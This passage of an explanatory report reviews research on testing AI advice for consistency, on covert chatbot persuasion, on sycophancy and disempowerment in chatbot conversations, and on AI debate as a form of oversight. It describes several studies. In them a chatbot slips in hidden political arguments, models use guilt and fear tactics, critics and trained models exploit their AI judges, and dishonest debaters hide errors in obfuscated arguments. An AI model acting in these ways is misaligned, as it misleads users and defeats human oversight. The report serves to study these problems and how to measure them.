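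For probabilities, Li and colleagues calculate how large a violation random variation alone would produce. Let *s* be the AI's probability that a statement is true and *n* its probability that the statement is not true, so that *s* + *n* should equal 1. The tester asks both questions twice and averages the following quantity over all the pairs:

|(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*n*₁ − *n*₂)| ÷ √2

The subtraction removes any constant bias and leaves only the variation between repeats. The difference between two noisy answers varies more than one answer does, and dividing by √2 corrects for this. Jev's result was 0.013, while its average violation was 0.064, about five times as large. Fluri and colleagues ran a similar check by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same forecasting question four times. Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong rewording violations.

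Repeating the question doesn't control for sensitivity to wording. Rephrasing a negative statement changed Jev's answer by 0.06 on average, about as much as the violation itself. A hospital could therefore add a second control that inserts an irrelevant fact, such as what the patient had for breakfast. If the breakfast detail changes as many recommendations as income does, the AI is unstable, but the hospital has no evidence that it treats poor patients differently.

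### Consistent but wrong

An AI that denied every request in the nursing-facility example would pass any test that varies the wording, ordering or patient background, but it would be wrong about the 890 patients in every 1,000 who needed the stay. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several checks, including negation and rewording, by answering 50 percent to everything. Altered cases in which the answer must change will expose systems that always give the same answer, but not an AI that applies a mistaken rule to everyone.

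Developers can also tune a system to pass the tests they expect it to face. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent on the negation test but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on the rewording test. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy a chosen rule. It became more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate. A deployer should therefore withhold some of its rules and cases from the developer, and be suspicious of a sudden improvement on a published test.

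Finally, a contradiction harms someone only if it affects a decision. A doctor doesn't see what the AI would have advised if her patient's income were different, and she may order the scan regardless of the advice. To test whether the advice changes decisions, a hospital could show doctors written cases, randomly varying the patient's income and whether the AI's advice appears. Suppose doctors without the advice order a scan for 70 percent of both rich and poor patients, while doctors with it order one for 72 percent of rich patients and 66 percent of poor ones. The advice has then introduced a gap of 6 percentage points. Reliably detecting that gap would take about 1,900 decisions by doctors in each of the four groups.

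## Chatbots and contested opinions: measuring influence where no answer is correct

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the government should pay every adult a universal basic income (UBI), a regular sum with no conditions attached, because the answer depends partly on what they value. The same is true of many personal questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a partner. An evaluator can't find the correct answer to such questions by waiting longer or asking more experts.

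Random assignment can still measure influence, as it did in the bail trial. But if a new chatbot feature raised support for UBI from 50 to 54 percent, supporters and opponents would disagree about whether the feature had made people's decisions worse, so calling the change harmful requires a separate standard.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to promote a political view. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how far this would move opinion. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the service for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

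For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of UBI. When a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs or taxes, the chatbot was to slip in one or two sentences against that view, at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

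The chatbot argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, so overall support could have stayed the same even if it persuaded people in both groups. The researchers therefore measured how far opinions moved towards the side the chatbot had taken. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Everyone without the instruction, before the final chat | People with the ordinary chatbot who chatted about autumn |
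| People compared | 2,566 | 1,406 |
| Shift on a three-question UBI scale, in standard deviations | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the three-question scale. On the monthly payment, the result is compatible with no effect or with a shift of nearly 4 points, which could decide a close election. Either way, the covert effect is far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

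One reason is that UBI rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics for everyone partway through to create more openings.

Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Brief remarks may persuade less, and in a typical covert conversation the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

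### What the trial could miss

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so if the ordinary version already favours one side, it could have moved both groups equally, and the comparison would miss that shift. Measuring a chatbot's whole influence requires a group that doesn't use one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned daily ChatGPT users to stop using it and checked their accounts for lapses. The experiment measured well-being and social life, but the same design would work for political opinions.

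The covert chatbot also always argued against the user, so the trial doesn't show whether a chatbot that agrees with people hardens their views. A determined company could train its model to be more persuasive, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to change easily, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

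The two main results also differ in timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. Much of the 21-point shift might have faded within those four weeks. In an earlier test on the same service, they paid participants to talk with a chatbot that either argued for the mental health benefits of social media or gave a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks.

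Finally, an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot drew one user in 1,000 into a delusion, the covert group would probably include only one or two such people, and a survey about UBI would not reveal them. Finding such cases requires searching a very large number of conversations.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly examining its own product.

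The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the problem rarely arises, such as purely technical ones, and ones where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below are from a summary by Anthropic.

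| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user relies on Claude to settle moral questions | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For a service with 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

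In tests, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The problem is so rare that if Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as severe for beliefs, half of the reported cases would be mistakes. The initial screening also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the reported rates too low. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates.

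They also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018 percent, or about 270, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a romantic interest or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

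The researchers consider these rates a likely lower bound, because they examined each conversation separately and a user who later regretted something might never have told Claude. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have believed the same conspiracy theory, or sent a message they regretted, without a chatbot's help. The study therefore identifies conversations worth investigating but can't show how much harm Claude caused.

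### Why satisfaction ratings can mislead

Claude's users can rate conversations thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that used ratings to look for harmful influence would therefore have judged these conversations to be fine.

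Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

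Unlike these comparisons, an experiment can show whether the same users would have preferred a different answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic version, which readily took the user's side, or one that did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent higher on being in the right and 10 percent lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and trusted it more.

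A developer that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to reconcile. It is less certain that this harmed them. The researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been in the right. The researchers also measured what participants intended to do rather than what they did.

Developers also use ratings to train chatbots, often through a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This result is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but it means this kind of training may not remove the problem.

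Changes in who gives feedback, and on which conversations, can distort trends. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are disempowering and 500 contain simple mistakes. If a better model makes fewer mistakes and users rate only 200 conversations with mistakes, the disempowering share rises from 5 to 7 percent, although the number of disempowering conversations is still 50. The share rose in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not rule out that a change like this caused the rise.

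Asking people again later avoids some of these problems. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, recommends following up with users days or weeks after a conversation, with their consent, and testing whether repeated use increases regret. People who agree to answer may differ from those who decline, so a deployer should also track how many decline.

Measuring whether people follow advice is a poor substitute for measuring how things turned out. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75 percent reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

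The choice of comparison group matters here too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,400 American adults that compared sycophantic, challenging and neutral chatbots with no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions, while the others only filled in surveys. A difference between a chatbot group and the no-chatbot group could come from the time people spent on their problems. Comparing the chatbot groups with each other avoids this confound.

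### Standards for harmful influence

Deciding which influence is harmful is a value judgement, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out. A standard can at least be neutral on the question under discussion, so that supporters and opponents of UBI could both accept it. As with altered cases, deployers should choose their standard before they see the results.

Influence could count as harmful if it relies on false statements. Fact-checkers can apply this standard even when the underlying question has no correct answer. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that in experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK, the most persuasive arguments were packed with factual claims, but the more information arguments contained, the less accurate they tended to be.

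However, AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that accurate claims can still mislead by omission. In the social media test, the researchers told one version of the chatbot to present the benefits and not to volunteer any harms, which it could have done using only true statements. People who used this version were less likely than those who used the balanced one to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

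**Concealment.** By another standard, influence is unacceptable if people don't notice it and couldn't easily notice it. The covert UBI instruction would fail this standard, although it hardly changed anyone's mind, and the open conversation might pass despite its much larger effect. Outsiders can look for concealed influence, for example by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.

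*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that much hidden influence isn't manipulation and that some manipulation isn't hidden. A hidden instruction to recommend a doctor to anyone with chest pain isn't manipulative, but a chatbot that openly makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off is. Concealment is also a matter of degree. In the UBI trial, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased.

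A deployer could instead look for manipulative tactics, hidden or not. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of changing people's views on public policy. Tactics such as guilt and fear appeared in 30 percent of its replies when they told it to use them, and in 9 percent when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds.

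How often a chatbot uses such tactics is therefore a poor measure of its effect. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, because it bypasses a person's reasoning. But they note that the EU AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so a regulator would still need a standard for judging outcomes.

**Later regret.** This standard leaves the judgement to the person affected, and a deployer can apply it with follow-up surveys. Its main weakness is that people who remain deceived, like the Claude users who kept believing in conspiracy theories, don't feel regret. A chatbot could reduce regret by deceiving people more thoroughly. People also sometimes regret sensible decisions that turned out badly.

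Influence could count as harmful if people would reject the change in their views after learning how it came about and hearing the other side. To approximate this in an experiment, researchers could follow a trial like the one on UBI by giving a random half of each group a briefing that discloses the hidden instruction and presents the best arguments on both sides. These results are invented.

| Support for the side the covert chatbot argued | No briefing | Briefing |
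|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 50% | 50% |
| Covert chatbot | 54% | 51% |

The briefing reduces the covert chatbot's effect from 4 points to 1, which suggests that people would reject most of the change on reflection. Reliably detecting that reduction would take about 8,900 people in each of the four groups, by the rule of thumb used for the bail trial.

The result would depend on the briefing, since a different selection of arguments might lead to a different "reflective" opinion. Some people might also return to their old view because they resent the deception, even if they still find the chatbot's arguments convincing. The test is weakest when months of conversation have changed what someone cares about, because that person would judge the change by their new values and might well approve of it.

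## Debate between AIs: helping people judge work they cannot check

Whether a long computer program has a security flaw is a question with a correct answer, unlike whether to introduce a basic income, but the person who must approve the program may be unable to find that answer. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising a system on tasks that the supervisor can't verify. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. A flaw that would take a person a week to find might take a minute to confirm once one of the AIs has pointed it out.

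Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they know. They hide the answer from a judge who knows less than the debating AIs, then measure whether the debate helps the judge find it. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI.

### Debate and consultancy

In a typical debate, researchers give two copies of the same AI different answers to defend. Each copy writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. The copies then read and reply to each other's arguments, usually for a fixed number of rounds. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

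Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can ask the AI questions but does not hear from an opponent.

In an early test, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote. With human debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. With AI debaters, which were worse at finding useful quotations, debate was no better than consultancy (judges were right 78 percent of the time after debate and 80 percent after consultancy). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan,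 Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar test with stronger models and found that debate helped both human and AI judges.

In both studies, a debater could settle a question by quoting a sentence that the judge had never seen. A doctor reviewing an AI's advice often has the whole medical record but lacks the time to read it, so these results may not apply to her.

### Beliefs before and after a debate

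Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research.

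Participants first chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. All of them then chose again. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41%) | 41 (51%) |
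| Started wrong, switched to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Started right, switched to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right after | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

After a debate, people who were wrong were three times as likely to switch as people who were right. The debate group started from a lower level, which left it more room to improve, but that can't explain this difference. After a consultancy, both were about equally likely to switch, and people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

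Even so, 58 percent is not clearly better than chance (95 percent interval: 47 to 68). The debate group began below 50 percent because about half its members held a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Most of these people still chose the false statement after the debate, although the share who were right rose from 20 to 44 percent.

People's confidence was a somewhat useful sign of whether they were right. After reading a debate on the statement they were judging, 61 percent of people were right, compared with 74 percent of those who were at least 75 percent confident. Combining three people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave 46 percent accuracy before the debate and 65 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate made them more confident but no more accurate.

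Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but the small model Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three, as one would expect if the judges share errors.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and the larger AI judges already knew most of these facts. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton likewise found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The new study also used short factual claims that no outside expert had verified, so it doesn't show whether debate helps people judge long or complicated work.

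### Training AIs with a critic

Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that another AI judges to be good. If the judge approves wrong answers, the model learns to produce more of them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic could make the judge more accurate. An AI called the proposer answers a question. A second copy of the same AI, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct.

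Nobody assigns the critic a side, and the judge sees the whole problem. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check.

The table gives the critic's benefit in points of macro-F1. This score averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which judges worked through the problem themselves.

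| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, and there were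 only five pairings in total, the study can't show which condition matters more.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds changed few verdicts, so a deployer could ask for one critique instead of running a full debate. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a deployer might do nearly as well by using the critic's verdict directly, as long as the critic is honest. The study did not test a critic that tried to deceive the judge.

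Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of the rewards but did not train a model with them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model with such rewards on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. They aimed to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that receive high rewards without being right. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, acted as judge. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected an answer. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

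Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed 45 percent of the gap. Staying near the peak for longer matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

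The method failed at first because the critic learned to write longer and longer objections, which convinced the judge, and soon won on almost every problem. About two-thirds of the answers were correct when training began, so the researchers could tell that something was wrong. They fixed the problem by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Kenton and colleagues warn that such limits can also prevent a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

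### When one adviser is enough

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that someone who asks a single chatbot for advice is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The chatbot argues for its answer and responds to questions, but nobody argues for the alternative. An ordinary chatbot is probably wrong less often than a consultant who must defend a false answer half the time, but its replies can still make a user more confident in a mistake.

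Zhang and colleagues work out when a person can rely on such an exchange. Each check that counts as evidence must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies, and the person must have a known minimum chance of carrying out the check correctly. Asking the AI to explain itself may help the person decide what to check, but a plausible explanation does not count as evidence.

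Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a list of 100 requirements, such as that a speaker's two talks don't overlap. She picks requirements at random and compares each with the original records. If the schedule has one conflict and she carries out 90 percent of checks correctly, each check has a 0.9 percent chance of finding it. The chance that the schedule passes *n* checks is then at most

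(1 − 0.9/100)ⁿ

which falls below 5 percent only after 332 checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and find the conflict with a probability of 99 percent, if her mistakes are independent. Random checks pay off when a false claim has to contain many errors. If every bad schedule had at least 20 conflicts, 16 random checks would be enough.

More checks also mean more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. Even an organiser who makes only one mistake per 1,000 checks would reject 26 percent of good schedules over the 299 checks she needs, if each mistake led to a rejection. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues also exclude contested judgements, because the method works only for claims that are definitely true or false.

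### Arguments too long to refute

An honest debater can win only by showing the judge what is wrong with a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-argument problem, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many difficult steps that an opponent who knows the conclusion is false still can't find the mistake.

If one step in a 500-step argument is false, an opponent who challenges a step at random has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the false one. Telling the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

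*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which one AI breaks a claim into parts and its opponent estimates the probability that each part is true. The opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. If it gives each of 500 parts a 99.8 percent chance of being true, and the parts are independent, then by these estimates the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being sound.

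But if each step had a 99.99 percent chance, the argument would be 95 percent likely to be sound, and few judges could tell 99.8 from 99.99 percent. The protocol's guarantee that a true claim can win therefore holds only if the claim has a supporting argument that does not depend on such tiny differences. Without this condition, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but a true claim may lose.

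*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this condition into a rule of the debate. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support a certain method, and says that 66 of them do. If her main claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. Ten such picks would catch her about 95 percent of the time.

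If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the method, one misdescribed paper could have changed the result, and Bob might have had to check all 50. Under the new rule he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

When checking a paper is too hard, the AIs break that question down in the same way. If each question splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 questions at the bottom. Bob's chance of reaching a false answer is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so repeating the debate 191 times would catch Alice 95 percent of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about how human judgements relate to each other.

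These guarantees assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. If everyone who could serve as judge holds the same false belief, like the imagined specialists who all misread a brain test, debate will still lead to the wrong answer.

### True statements that mislead

A judge who checks every statement in a debate can still form a false belief. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that selected true statements led most of 14 language models to accept unsupported claims, and that a majority vote or a review by another model often did not prevent this.

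The judge can also reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater often has several honest ways to win and can choose the one that serves another purpose. For example, an AI that correctly argues that a type of drug has side effects could take all its examples from one manufacturer. The judge would be right about the drugs but might think worse of that company than the evidence justifies.

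An opponent whose only goal is to win has little reason to object to the examples, since they are true and the company isn't the subject of the debate. A deployer could instruct the critic to point out important omissions as well as false statements. The deployer could also ask judges about related matters before and after the debate.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Researchers can measure whether debate works only on questions whose answers they know, such as those in mathematics, code or trivia. Deployers need it for work where nobody knows the right answer, such as a research plan or a treatment decision. To rely on it there, they have to assume that a method that works on questions with known answers will also work on these.

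Simulations by Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail even between two sets of multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it and decided whether to accept them. The table shows how often Haiku accepted the first answer unchanged.

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67% | 15% |
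| Humanity's Last Exam (harder questions) | 25% | 32% |

Acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right on the first set, but no evidence on the second. A deployer that had tested the pair only on the first set would not have known this. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its questioner, did better on the harder set, accepting 73 percent of right answers and 37 percent of wrong ones. The method may therefore stop working when questions become too hard for the checker, and a deployer without the correct answers can't tell when that happens.

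A second obstacle is that objections are usually less decisive in other fields than in code and mathematics. A critic can supply an input that makes a program crash, and the judge can run the program to check. But if a critic says that a research plan lacks a suitable control group, experts may disagree about whether that matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate works for research tasks of this kind.

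Researchers also have the correct answers while they design the method. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the critic's benefit in the largest Qwen pairing from 14 to 7 points. A developer without the answers could not have told which prompt gave more accurate verdicts, or whether a critic that won every debate was finding real errors or exploiting the judge.

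*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on tasks without checkable answers learned to write text that exploited AI judges. The stronger judge used in place of ground truth also gave these models high scores, so anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

A deployer can test whether a critic helps reviewers with its own kind of work by planting errors. Suppose it takes 100 finished reports that specialists have checked closely and inserts a serious mistake in half of them. Reviewers working alone reject 20 of the 50 flawed reports and 5 of the 50 sound ones. A similar group with a critic's help rejects 35 flawed reports and 7 sound ones, which is 15 more flawed reports caught and two more false alarms. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, and nobody can plant a mistake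 that all the specialists would make themselves.

Using questions whose answers will be known later avoids this problem. For example, a research funder could record its judges' verdicts on a hundred scientific claims, then wait for other laboratories to repeat the experiments. If the answer will never be known, a team of specialists who spend a month on each case could provide a better standard than a judge with an hour, though not a perfect one.

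If a critic helps less as the known-answer questions get harder, a deployer has little reason to expect it to help on questions that are harder still. If it helps at every difficulty level, across different subjects and with AIs instructed to deceive the judge, that would make it much more plausible that the critic also helps on questions without known answers, but would not prove it.

### Choosing cases for human review

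A critic can be useful even if nobody trusts its verdicts, because a deployer can use it to decide which cases people should examine. The cases it selects then only have to contain errors more often than randomly selected cases do.

Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 benefits decisions a month and 200 contain a serious error. A critic flags 80 percent of the flawed drafts and 5 percent of the sound ones.

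| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No serious error | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, but reviewers who read the 650 flagged drafts could find up to 160 errors, compared with about 13 in a random sample of 650 drafts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that false alarms can outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. With 20 flawed drafts a month instead of 200, only 3 percent of the flags would be correct, and reviewers might stop taking them seriously.

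Reviewers should also read a random sample of the drafts that the critic did not flag, as with the insurance denials that nobody appealed. The sample has to be large to be informative. If they read 300 drafts and find one error, the critic could have missed anywhere from 1 to about 170 errors that month.

There may be more flags than the staff can read, so the deployer also needs a way to rank them. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how much a person's opinion is likely to improve the decision. These are not always the cases where the AI is least certain. If an AI can't tell which of two illnesses a patient has, but both need the same treatment, asking a doctor won't help the patient.

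People can also review part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes a system in which an AI assesses every factor in a long document and a person re-examines only a limited number of them. For a legal brief with 300 citations, a critic could pick out the 20 most doubtful, and a lawyer could look up all 20 in an afternoon.

Reviewers may rely on the critic too much, like the weaker judges that stopped checking answers once they had read a critique. To test for this, a deployer can hide the critique in a random half of the flagged cases and mix in some unflagged cases without marking them. Suppose reviewers reject 25 percent of the flagged drafts when they see the critique and 15 percent when they don't. The critic may have caused the difference by helping reviewers find real errors or by persuading them of errors that don't exist, so specialists who haven't seen the critiques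 should judge a sample of drafts from both halves.
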